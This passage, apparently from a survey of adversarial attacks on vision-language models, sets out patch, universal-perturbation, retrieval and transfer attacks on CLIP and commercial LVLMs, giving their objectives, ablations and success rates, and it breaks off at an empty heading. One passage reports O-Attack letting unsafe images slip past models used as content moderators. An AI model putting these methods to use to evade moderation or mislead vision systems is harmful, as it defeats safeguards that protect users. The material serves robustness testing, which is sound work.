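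### AdvCLIP: one patch for many images and tasks

In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack to address this problem, which they illustrate with a picture of a dog that lands among the cats in image space but still retrieves text about dogs. The victim keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains only a small layer on top. The attacker has downloaded the same encoder but doesn't know what data it was trained on or what task it will be used for. Zhou and colleagues call this setting "quasi-black-box", although the attacker has full access to the image encoder.

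The attack produces one visible patch, covering about 3% of the picture, which goes in the bottom right corner of every image. To make it work on pictures and tasks the attacker has never seen, Zhou and colleagues combine two kinds of damage. The first is to push each patched image away from both its own clean embedding and its caption's. The second is to scramble which images are neighbours. For this they build a graph in which the weight of the link from image j to image i is

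p(i|j) = ( 2 − (dᵢⱼ − ρⱼ) ) / Σₖ ( 2 − (dⱼₖ − ρⱼ) )

Here d is the cosine distance between two embeddings (1 minus their similarity, so between 0 and 2), and ρⱼ is the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 0.3 and another image is at 0.8, their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1.5. The attack makes the graph of the patched images as different as possible from the graphs of the clean images and their captions. This term rules out a patch that shifts every embedding the same way, because that would leave the graph almost unchanged. In tests on CLIP's ResNet-50 version, pushing embeddings away without disturbing the graph worked poorly.

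A generator network G draws the patch from a fixed block of random noise z. With m equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

x̃ = x · (1 − m) + G(z) · m

The generator minimises a weighted sum of four losses: 10 times the loss for pushing embeddings away, 5 times the loss for the graph, a penalty on the size of the change, and a penalty when a second network can tell patched images from ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues chose a generator because they expected it to find features that move images far from their original class. The images should then stay misclassified even if an owner later trains a new layer, which shifts the class boundaries.

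AdvCLIP tested its patches on five versions of CLIP and eight datasets, using four datasets for both retrieval and classification and the other four for classification only. Its "attack success rate" is the drop in the system's score, in percentage points. Patches trained on NUS-WIDE, a collection of captioned web photographs, lowered classification accuracy by about 60 points on average, ranging from 43 on the Wikipedia dataset to 73 on XmediaNet. In retrieval, the drop was 59 to 72 points for the ViT-B/16 version and 20 to 48 for ResNet-101. On the Pascal dataset with ResNet-50, an older patch method lowered the two retrieval scores by 30 and 21 points, compared with 67 and 59 for AdvCLIP.

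Zhou and colleagues also tried three defences. Adding random noise to the input reduced the system's normal accuracy more than it weakened the attack, and pruning the encoder's weights did not stop the attack without also harming normal performance. With the third defence, adversarial training of the downstream layer, the drops on Pascal for ViT-B/16 were 77 and 76 points, compared with 66 without it. This is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the encoder remained as vulnerable as before. None of the three defences involves detecting the patch, although it is always in the same corner.

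### Universal perturbations since AdvCLIP

A universal perturbation is a single δ that an attacker adds to every image. Once computed, it can be applied with almost no further computation, so it is convenient for testing large image collections. Huang and colleagues compute theirs by pushing perturbed images away from their original embeddings, as in the first objective above, and averaging over many images and encoders. Their perturbation budget is 12/255.

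Using dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only a few at a time. It picks those with the highest value of

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

where Rᵢ is a running average of how similar encoder i still finds the clean and attacked images, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the perturbation has not yet fooled, and the second favours those it has rarely tried.

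Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pool. They define success as the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% accuracy counts as 75%. Across eight classification datasets, a perturbation from one encoder had a success rate of 48.4%, and perturbations from pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders reached 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. The best earlier method reached 51.6%.

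The size of the pool seems to matter much more than the selection rule. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than the formula. Random selection therefore keeps most of the improvement over a single encoder, although Huang and colleagues describe their measure of which encoders remain unfooled as the main driver of success. A tester can start with random selection, which is simpler. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.

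The perturbations themselves look odd. Many resemble buildings with scraps of nonsensical writing, though CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese.

Huang and colleagues also reran AdvCLIP using files from its official repository and measured an average loss of only about 3%. Poor transfer to unfamiliar encoders cannot fully explain this result, because the nine encoders include OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101, which are also the names of the two AdvCLIP variants they tested. On CIFAR-10, their average loss across the nine encoders was 0.9%. Zhou and colleagues had reported accuracy losses of 41 and 83 points on that dataset for ViT-B/16, depending on the patch's training data, and even the smaller loss on that one encoder would bring the average above 4%. One difference is that Huang and colleagues used zero-shot classification, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained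 classifiers on the embeddings. Anyone using AdvCLIP as a baseline should first check that it works on the encoder for which it was made.

Work in 2026 extends universal attacks to other inputs. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a universal image perturbation with a fixed replacement word for captions, and *LAMP* (2026) learns perturbations for models that take several images at once.

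### Attacks on image-text retrieval

In retrieval, the system ranks captions for an image or images for a caption. Researchers usually let the attacker change both, typically by perturbing the image within 2/255 and replacing one word of the caption. An attack succeeds if the correct match came first before the attack but no longer does.

The earliest method in this line, Sep-Attack (2022), attacks the image and the caption one after the other. Co-Attack, introduced alongside it, adds a loss that makes the two changes work together. Set-level Guidance Attack, or SGA (2023), replaces the single pair with a set, using rescaled and noisy copies of the image along with its various captions. It also introduced a three-stage procedure that later methods kept:

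1. Change the caption to move it away from the clean image.
2. Change the image to move it away from the altered caption.
3. Return to the clean caption and change it again, this time to move it away from the altered image.

Two successors, DRA (2024) and SA-AET (2025), add more elaborate losses and image variations to these stages. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that much of this complexity is unnecessary or even harmful, and propose a shorter method, SimVLA.

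SimVLA changes the first two stages and omits the third. Earlier methods chose which word to replace by masking each word in turn and seeing which omission changed the caption's embedding most. SimVLA instead compares each masked caption with the average embedding of four noisy copies of the image, so it picks the word that matters most to the match between caption and image. Before attacking the image, it deletes the caption word least relevant to it, so that the perturbation is not wasted on moving the image's embedding away from a word like "owner" when the owner is out of shot.

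The following results are for finding captions for images in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. In the first column of numbers, the attacker has access to the victim model, a ViT version of CLIP. In the second, the attacker computes the attack on ALBEF, a model that also has layers combining image and text, and tests it on the same CLIP model.

| Attack | What it changes | Made on CLIP itself | Made on ALBEF |
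|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 69.6% | 8.3% |
| BERT-Attack | one word | 28.3% | 29.2% |
| Sep-Attack | both | 78.7% | 29.8% |
| Co-Attack | both | 91.7% | 29.6% |
| SGA | both | 99.1% | 32.4% |
| DRA | both | 99.0% | 36.7% |
| SA-AET | both | 98.7% | 37.8% |
| SimVLA | both | 95.2% | 52.5% |

SimVLA is clearly the strongest when the attacker lacks the victim model, but it is weaker than SGA when the attacker has it. The difference grows under a stricter criterion, which counts an attack as successful only if the correct caption falls out of the top ten. SGA then succeeds on 94.9% of the pairs and SimVLA on 82.3%. SGA, the 2023 method, is still the better choice for a tester who knows the encoder.

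Ren and colleagues attribute this trade-off to overfitting, in which extra optimisation exploits quirks of the model it is run on. Removing SGA's third stage left image and caption slightly less dissimilar on ALBEF but raised success on CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7%. The effect is less clear for the other methods. Removing the stage changed DRA's success from 36.7% to 36.6% and SA-AET's from 37.8% to 38.2%. Most of SimVLA's advantage in this comparison comes from how it chooses the word. With the old way of choosing, its success falls from 52.5% to 41.6%, whereas keeping the irrelevant word lowers it by only one point.

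In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) address the same overfitting differently. They compute a second perturbation on a nearly featureless average image, treat its gradient as an estimate of model-specific biases, and remove the part of the main gradient that points in the same direction.

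SimVLA also ran faster and used less graphics memory than SA-AET. It took 2,873 seconds and 4.5 GB, compared with 8,040 seconds and 9.7 GB for SA-AET, though SA-AET ran on a different graphics card. SGA took 3,213 seconds.

The table also shows that much of the transferred success comes from changing the caption. Replacing one word, with no change to the image, gives a 29.2% success rate, and Co-Attack's image perturbation adds almost nothing. The rules do not require the new word to preserve the caption's meaning, and with five replacements SimVLA reaches 93.9%. A caption with five changed words may no longer describe the picture. These rates are therefore of little use for predicting the success of an attacker who can upload an image but cannot edit the captions it is compared with. Image-only attacks are a more suitable test for that case.

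### Making an image match an unrelated input

Pulling an image towards a text can produce a much closer match than any genuine pair has. Zhang and colleagues call the results adversarial illusions. They paired 100 ImageNet pictures with random labels and ran PGD for 7,500 steps to minimise 1 − cos( f(x+δ), g(t\*) ). For ImageBind they found:

| Budget | Average similarity to the chosen label | Classified as the chosen label |
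|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Genuine pairs of pictures and labels had an average similarity of 0.29, and the encoder classified 67% of those pictures correctly. At 0.96, the adversarial image's embedding lies among the text embeddings, across the gap that separates them from the embeddings of ordinary photographs.

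The same method works on sound, although ImageBind's developers never trained it on pairs of sounds and texts. The attack could align any recording with a chosen text, and classification success reached 100% once the perturbation was large enough. On thermal images, all attacks succeeded with perturbations of 8/255 or more, but that test had only two labels, "person" and "street", and the encoder already mislabelled 32% of the unaltered images.

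Zhang and colleagues also gave the embeddings of attacked pictures to an image generator, and a separate classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the generated images. For comparison, it assigned the correct label to 42% of the images generated from unaltered pictures. The attacker's target can be a type of input that the program doesn't accept. For example, an attacker can alter a picture so that its embedding is close to a sentence's, even when the target program is a service that turns pictures into spoken descriptions and takes no text.

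How closely an adversarial image's embedding must match its target depends on the program that uses the embedding. In a version of the attack that doesn't use gradients, a similarity of 0.26 was enough to mislead ImageBind's classifier almost every time but had almost no effect on the image generator. When the attack continued to 0.37, it succeeded on the generator 38% of the time. Testers should therefore base the stopping point on the final output they care about.

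Attackers should also include any fixed preprocessing in the gradient calculation. JPEG compression reduced the attack success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues added a differentiable approximation of JPEG to the optimisation, the success rate with compression rose to 88%.

Attacks on the embedding do not transfer to every system built from CLIP, however. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, tested DenseCLIP, an object detector made by training CLIP further. At 8/255, PGD on the original CLIP cut the share of correct first results in retrieval from 46.2% to 0.1%, but DenseCLIP's detection score only fell from 24.0 to 20.3. Attacking DenseCLIP reduced its score to zero but left retrieval at 42.1%. Liu and colleagues damaged both by using 6/255 of the budget on the detector first and the remaining 2/255 on CLIP, which lowered the detection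 score to 5.1 and retrieval to 0.2%. The detector differs from CLIP in its further training and its reliance on local detail, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

### Attacking only the vision encoder of an LVLM

LVLMs also depend on local detail, because many of them take the patch embeddings and discard the whole-image one. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, accordingly push the patch embeddings away from their clean values and ignore everything after the encoder. They give two mathematical arguments for this. The first concerns models whose projector is a single matrix W. If the attack changes the patch embeddings by Δz, the change in what the language model receives satisfies

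‖change after projection‖ ≥ σ(W) · ‖Δz‖

where σ(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. As long as σ(W) is above zero, the projector cannot cancel the attack. This guarantees only that the language model's input changes, and whether its answer changes is a matter for experiment.

The second argument is that attacking the patches directly affects the language model's input more than attacking the whole-image embedding. Under the paper's assumptions, the whole-image attack has at most about 3/√n times the effect of the direct attack, where n is the number of patches. For the CLIP version used in the paper, √n is 16, so the whole-image attack is less than a fifth as strong. Measurements also showed that the features changed much more under the direct attack.

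Mei and colleagues report that the encoder attack, at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, cut scores by up to 94.5% for captioning and 75.7% for answering questions about images. A conventional attack through the whole model needs a separate run for each task, and images made for captioning did little harm to question answering. A single encoder attack worked on both tasks and took about an eighth of the time of an established full-model attack.

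Zini and colleagues provide newer evidence from four open models, in which the vision encoder makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. They ran 50-step attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, moving the encoder's output either away from that of the original or towards that of a random target picture. They used a small language model to judge the descriptions the models then produced. The results at their smallest perturbation budget, 0.05 (about 13/255), were as follows.

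| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The untargeted rates are high enough to show that an attacker can mislead these models without using the language model. They are probably somewhat inflated, because 13/255 is a large perturbation budget for an attack with full access to the encoder, and Zini and colleagues report no failure rate for random noise of the same size.

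They describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. That result would be a poor basis for deployment, though.

Success stayed near 2% even when the perturbation budget rose fourfold to 51/255, enough to change a picture drastically. When a larger budget makes no difference, the optimisation may be failing, for instance because 50 steps are too few; the illusions on ImageBind took 7,500. A longer run with other step sizes and starting points would show whether the model resists the attack or the attack was too weak.

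Restricting the gradient to the encoder greatly reduces computation. On the two models that Zini and colleagues measured, it cut memory use from 44–47% of an 80 GB graphics card to 13–16%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes, so the exact speed-up is unknown. Anyone with a single mid-range graphics card can run the encoder attack.

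## Carrying an attack over to models whose encoder is hidden

A tester without the weights of a commercial model such as GPT-5.4 has to rely on transfer. The usual method is to alter an image until public CLIP encoders match it to a target image, then submit it to the commercial model. Early attacks almost always failed, but the best ones published in 2026 have reported average success rates of 67% to 77% at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

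### Why a perturbation can carry over

Separately trained encoders can respond to a perturbation in the same way if it adds features that all of them recognise. Studies of the perturbations support this explanation. Li and colleagues amplified those from several attacks and found almost no trace of the target image in the ones from AttackVLM, the earliest method they tested. Perturbations from their own M-Attack, which transfers far better, contained fine details of the target. Nie and colleagues saw outlines of the target's objects in the perturbations from their O-Attack. A perturbation that transfers thus seems to be partly a faint image of the target. Testers can check how much the optimisation adds to this by blending the target image into the source within the same budget and scoring the result.

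However, much of what improves the match on one encoder is peculiar to that encoder. A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that each encoder's gradient is the sum of a part that all encoders share and a part of its own, which is three times as long and unrelated to the others. The cosine between one encoder's gradient and the shared direction is then 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. Averaging over M encoders raises it to

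1 / √(1 + 9/M)

which is 0.50 for three encoders and 0.60 for five. Real encoders gain less than this from averaging, because models with similar designs or training data also have quirks in common.

### AttackVLM and the early failures

Later targeted transfer attacks on LVLMs have largely followed AttackVLM (2023). *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes its two objectives, which move the altered image's embedding towards the embedding of either a target text or a target image. Both use the encoder's final-layer embedding of the whole image. Matching to a target image transferred better than matching to a target text, and most later attacks also match to an image.

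Li and colleagues ran AttackVLM on 100 image pairs against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. It succeeded on at most 2% of the pairs, whichever of three CLIP encoders served as the surrogate. It does better on open models, where the choice of surrogate matters more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested it on five open models and found average success rates of 12.4% with CLIP ViT-B/32, 18.2% with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 33.0% with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION data.

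Using several surrogates did not by itself make attacks transfer reliably. SSA-CWA (2023), which averages over an ensemble of encoders and varies the image's frequency content, had a 22% success rate on Google's Bard chatbot in its original test. In Li and colleagues' test, its success rate was between 4% and 9% on the three commercial models.

Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the use of a single target. One photograph of a sheep, for example, shows only one appearance of the animal, so the perturbation can adapt to how the surrogate happens to represent that photograph. Their attack generates a pool of pictures from a text prompt and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the prompt's. It then pulls the altered image towards all of them at once, with more weight on the closer ones. M-Attack, published a year earlier, used a single target and varied the altered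 image instead.

### Random crops and three encoders

M-Attack repeats the following steps, usually 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop from the altered image, covering between half and all of its area, and enlarge it to the full image size.
2. Embed the crop and the target image with three CLIP encoders, and average the three cosine similarities. The target may be whole or randomly cropped too.
3. Move every pixel value in the crop one small step in the direction that raises this average, without exceeding the budget.

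With C for the random crop, x\* for the target image and fₘ for encoder m, the attack maximises

(1/3) Σₘ cos( fₘ(C(x + δ)), fₘ(x\*) )

The crop changes at every step, so a pattern that works at only one position or size gains little. Features that resemble part of the target in many crops build up, especially near the centre, which most crops include. Changing the crop also suits an attacker who does not know how the victim model resizes or divides its input.

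Li and colleagues found that cropping only the altered image worked almost as well as cropping both images. When they left the altered image whole, most attacks failed, whether or not they cropped the target. Randomly rotating or shifting the altered image also gave decent results, while random colour changes gave much worse ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from varying which part of the picture the encoder receives and where that part appears.

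The three encoders are ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-g/14, which was trained on LAION-2B. The number after each slash is the side length of the encoder's patches in pixels. Used alone, the encoders with small patches produced perturbations with finer detail, while ViT-B/32, which has the largest patches, preserved more of the target's overall structure. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

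### The closest match and the weakest transfer

The M-Attack paper by Li and colleagues compares methods of matching an altered image to a target image. The variant without cropping, which matches the whole altered image to the whole target, achieved the highest similarity between the two on the surrogate models but the lowest success rate on the victim models.

This is overfitting, which Ren and colleagues also blamed for the trade-off they found in attacks on retrieval. If the framing never changes, the optimiser can raise the similarity score with pixel patterns that affect these particular encoders in this framing but add nothing that another model would recognise. Cropping makes the optimisation harder and lowers the final score, but more of that score comes from features that encoders share.

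Similarity on the surrogates is therefore a poor basis for choosing between attack methods, or between settings of one method. It is better to compare them on an encoder kept out of the optimisation, preferably one with a different design. The finding applies only to comparisons between methods, so it does not imply that, among images made with the same method, those with lower similarity transfer better.

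### More views in each step

A single random crop gives a noisy estimate of the direction that would improve the attack across all crops. M-Attack-v2 (2026) reduces the noise by averaging over several crops in each step, and also matches the image to additional targets. Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack and its successors the same five encoders, budget and number of steps, and tested them on 1,000 image pairs with six commercial models. The average success rate was 34.8% for M-Attack and 53.7% for M-Attack-v2.

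That comparison does not separate the effect of the extra crops from that of the extra targets. An experiment with O-Attack, which also averages over crops, varies only the number of crops. With 3, 5, 8 and 10 crops per step, average success on six commercial models was 71.7%, 75.2%, 77.3% and 81.4%. The time per image rose from 86 to 245 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

Jia and colleagues' own attack, IAU-FOA, adds another kind of variation. At every step it makes five copies of the altered image, with brightness multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and the three colour channels rescaled at random. Without these copies, average success on 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Colour changes gave poor results in the M-Attack paper, but Li and colleagues used them in place of cropping, whereas IAU-FOA uses them alongside other ways of improving transfer.

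Most of the gain also doesn't depend on changing brightness or colour. Admix, an older technique that blends a little of other images into each copy, reached 81.8% with the same number of copies. A tester who already uses some form of augmentation can therefore expect only a small benefit from switching to this one.

### Matching parts of the picture

The embedding of a whole image compresses its content into one list of numbers, which can lose the detail that makes a sheep look like a sheep. FOA-Attack (2025) therefore matches parts of the two images as well. Pairing patches by position would often pair unrelated things, because the source and target have different layouts. FOA-Attack instead groups each image's patch embeddings into K clusters and finds the cheapest way to pair the clusters, a problem known as optimal transport. Write aᵢ for the clusters of the altered image and bⱼ for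 those of the target. The method chooses non-negative weights Pᵢⱼ to minimise

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · ( 1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) )

subject to the rule that the weights for every cluster add up to 1/K. It then changes the pixels so that the heavily weighted pairs become more similar.

FOA-Attack improved modestly on M-Attack, by 4.9 percentage points on average in Jia and colleagues' test and by 4.6 points on the six commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested for PRAF-Attack. These gains also include the effect of a second change, a rule that adjusts the weight of each encoder during the attack. In the PRAF-Attack study, FOA-Attack took 245 seconds per image, compared with 105 for M-Attack.

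IAU-FOA, its successor, relaxes the rule about equal weights. A patch of sky in the source may have no counterpart in a target photographed indoors, and forcing a match can push the optimisation in a direction that suits only the surrogate. IAU-FOA therefore gives less weight to clusters with poor matches. In an ablation, the full method has an average success rate of 85.5%, compared with 81.2% with equal weights and 69.2% with no matching of parts. Most of the benefit comes from matching parts at all. The gain from matching parts is also much larger here than FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack, so its value seems to depend on what else the attack does.

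The same ablation casts some doubt on IAU-FOA's rule for weighting encoders, which gives more weight to those whose similarity to the target has recently risen. The rule scored 85.5%, compared with 80.0% for equal weights and 81.7% for random weights. Since random weights did at least as well as equal ones, the rule's 3.8-point lead over random weights on 100 image pairs is weak evidence that it helps.

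PRAF-Attack uses less computation to match parts. It compares patches by position but keeps only the 60% that match best. Removing this filter lowered the average success rate across five models from 81.4% to 76.2%. The complete attack took 109 seconds per image, 4 seconds more than M-Attack.

### Encoders trained in other ways

Averaging over three CLIP encoders cannot cancel a quirk they all share. MPCAttack (2026) adds two models that were trained differently, DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small open LVLM. It combines their features through contrastive matching, which favours similarity to the target over similarity to other images.

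In Jia and colleagues' test it averaged 58.9%, against 34.8% for M-Attack with the same five models, so the extra encoders cannot explain its lead. Adding them also seems to do little for M-Attack, whose success rate on GPT-5.4 was 21.9% with all five in that test and 23.0% with the usual three in Wang and colleagues' test, though the two studies used different target images.

MPCAttack's average also combines uneven results. On the two GPT and two Claude models in Jia and colleagues' test, it was within one percentage point of M-Attack-v2. On the two Gemini models, it led by 67.3% to 52.5% and by 67.5% to 50.6%. Wang and colleagues also found its largest leads on Gemini models. This may be because Gemini's encoders have more in common with DINOv2 or InternVL than the other families' encoders do, but Google has not published the details needed to check this. The best attack on one company's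 model may therefore offer a tester no advantage on another's.

### Using layers before the last one

A vision encoder processes an image through a series of layers, and most of the attacks described so far match only the output of the last. Wang, Luo and colleagues' attack also uses some of the layers before it, and so does PRAF-Attack. To choose them, PRAF-Attack computes two gradients on the unaltered image. One is for the usual match at the final layer, averaged over the surrogates. The other is for a match at layer l of encoder n. It then ranks the layers by

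cos( gradient at the final layer, gradient at layer l of encoder n )

A high value means that improving the match at that layer also improves the final match. PRAF-Attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth, because neighbouring layers often hold nearly the same information. This worked better than using the top three.

Removing the layer selection did more damage than removing any other component. Average success over five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8%, and the loss varied greatly between them:

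- on LLaVA-1.6, from 94% to 90%;
- on Claude 4.6, from 76% to 60%;
- on Gemini 3.1, from 76% to 51%;
- on GPT-5.4, from 69% to 36%.

LLaVA models use a CLIP encoder, so the surrogates' final layer is already a good guide to them. The earlier layers seem to matter most when the victim's encoder is less like CLIP, which a black-box tester has to plan for. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain with only 100 image pairs per model, but the drop on GPT-5.4 is far too large to be due to chance.

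Nie and colleagues looked for a reason why other layers help. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. Let X and Y hold the two networks' features for the same images, one image per row, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when images that resemble each other in one network also do so in the other, even if the two sets of features differ in length.

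The comparison covered 1,000 captioned photographs, two CLIP encoders and the vision encoders of two open LVLMs, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL 3.5. In CLIP, several pairs of late image and text layers matched at least as well as the final pair. The similarity between CLIP and the LVLM encoders was also not highest at the final layers. For instance, the larger CLIP encoder resembled InternVL's more closely in some earlier layers. An attack that uses only the final layer may therefore miss the part of CLIP that other encoders resemble most.

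O-Attack acts on this by matching the image across a block of late layers, which in the largest encoder covers the last 15 image layers and the last 5 text layers. It pulls the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source, in addition to matching the target image. It also uses dropout, which randomly disables a small fraction of each encoder's internal signals at every step, so that the perturbation never faces exactly the same encoder twice. Its objective rewards a high average similarity and penalises disagreement between encoders and crops:

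average similarity − λ · variance of the similarity

Averages over six commercial models show what each part contributes.

- M-Attack has a success rate of 39.7%.
- O-Attack without late layers, captions or dropout reaches 59.8%.
- Adding captions alone raises this to 60.7%.
- Adding late layers as well raises it to 71.2%.
- The full method, with dropout, reaches 81.4%.

Using late layers thus adds about 10 points, but the simplest variant, which doesn't use them, already achieves nearly half of the total improvement over M-Attack. That variant includes the new objective and, by default, ten crops per step. Dropout needs careful tuning, since three other dropout schedules gave between 72.7% and 75.8%, not much better than leaving it out.

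The CKA analysis is at most suggestive. It covers two open victims and only the last five layers of each model, while the attack uses many more layers. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that high CKA does not guarantee transfer. The ablations in the two papers are stronger evidence because they measure attack success on the victims directly.

O-Attack also did better with more surrogates, though the fourth added only 0.8 percentage points. It averaged 60.0% with one CLIP encoder, 70.3% or 74.9% with two, depending on the pair, 81.4% with three, and 82.2% with four. Even with one encoder, it did better than FOA-Attack with three, which had 46.2%, so how an attack uses its surrogates can matter more than how many it has.

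### Asking another model where to look

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy instead study how to distribute the perturbation budget across the image. Their attack, VISTA, hides random regions of the source image and records how an LVLM's answers change. It then allows larger pixel changes in the regions that affected the answers most. The LVLM can be an open model, Qwen3-VL, so the attacker never queries the victim model while making the image.

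This version succeeded on 64% of image pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 9% for M-Attack. The M-Attack figure is suspiciously low, since three other teams measured between 42.5% and 44.2% on Claude 4.6 under a stricter criterion, so VISTA's advantage is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. VISTA's success rate rose to 70% with 121 queries per image to the victim itself. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also had people check 300 of the automatic judge's verdicts. The reviewers agreed with 93.7% of the verdicts, which gives some support to the scoring method that all these studies share.

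### Results on commercial models

The results below come from the papers that introduced each attack, except for the AttackVLM figures, which are from Li and colleagues. An attack succeeds if the judge's similarity score for the two captions passes the stated cut-off. Where the table gives one rate for several models, that rate is the average across them.

| Attack | Date of test or paper | Victim models | Budget | Cut-off | Success | M-Attack in the same test |
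|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | 16/255 | above 0.3 | 0–2% | 95%, 78%, 29% |
| PRAF-Attack | May 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, Claude 4.6 and 4.7 | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 75.1% | 43.4% |
| O-Attack | September 2026 | ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 77.1% | 36.2% |
| VISTA, no victim queries | October 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16/255 | at least 0.3 | 93%, 81%, 64% | 96%, 81%, 9% |
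| IAU-FOA | October 2026 | GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 75.0% | 34.8% |
| IAU-FOA | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 66.7% | not tested |

The other seven models in the O-Attack test are Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M3, GLM-4.6V, MiMo V2.5, Step 3.7 and a version of Grok, which Nie and colleagues label 4.3 in their results and 4.1 Fast in their list of model identifiers. They describe all ten as frontier models, but several are smaller or cheaper members of their families. Success ranged from 62.3% on MiMo to 85.7% on Grok. They also tested 14 other widely used models, on which O-Attack averaged 81.7%. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 was the most resistant, with a success rate of 49.2% for O-Attack and no more than 23.4% for any earlier attack.

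These rates depend heavily on the budget. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack averaged 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack fell from 39.7% to 12.2% over the same range, so O-Attack at 8/255 was stronger than M-Attack at 16/255.

Of the two rows for IAU-FOA, the one with the lower figure, 66.7%, gives the better estimate of how well the attack works on an unfamiliar model. Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by comparing results on the six commercial models used in the main test. An attacker who could not query those models would have had to guess the settings. The five models in the August test were not used to choose them. MPCAttack averaged 45.2% on those five, so IAU-FOA's lead was 21.5 points, compared with 16.1 on the six older models.

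The papers on PRAF-Attack, O-Attack and IAU-FOA don't compare these attacks with one another, but all three include MPCAttack, which can serve as a common baseline. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack beat MPCAttack by 33.7 points, IAU-FOA by 28.2 and PRAF-Attack by 22.5. In the same order, the leads were 4.9, 12.3 and 2.1 points on Claude 4.6, and 3.3, 11.4 and 7.7 on Gemini 3.1. No attack had the largest lead on all three models. A tester with enough computing time should run both O-Attack and IAU-FOA, count an image as vulnerable if either succeeds, and report the two success rates separately.

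Nie and colleagues also tested whether O-Attack could get unsafe images past a moderator. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images showed illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' explanations for their verdicts often described harmless content, such as a decorated kitchen in place of a violent scene.

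Image jailbreaks have been much harder to transfer, as Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024. They must make a model comply with harmful requests, whereas the attacks in this section only have to change the model's description of a picture.

### Whether newer models resist better

OpenAI's models have become harder to attack, though not at every release. In Wang and colleagues' test, M-Attack's success rate was 45 percentage points lower on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, and PRAF-Attack's was 32 points lower. Jia and colleagues found that IAU-FOA succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.5 (69.6%) than on GPT-5.4 (67.2%), but less often on the three GPT-5.6 models (55.7% to 61.4%).

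Anthropic's models show no such improvement. M-Attack succeeded on 29% of 100 pairs with Claude 3.5 at a cut-off of 0.3, but those three other teams measured success rates above 42% with Claude 4.6 at the stricter cut-off of 0.5. IAU-FOA reached 74.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82.2% on Opus 4.8 and 75.6% on Opus 5. On Google's models, IAU-FOA reached 78.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 77.6% with 3.5 Flash and 81.2% with 3.7 Flash.

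A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer, and better attacks can cancel the progress that does occur. PRAF-Attack's 60.8% on GPT-5.4 is not far below M-Attack's 68.1% on GPT-4o. The table does not include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so anyone deploying those models needs to test them directly.

### Whether more reasoning helps

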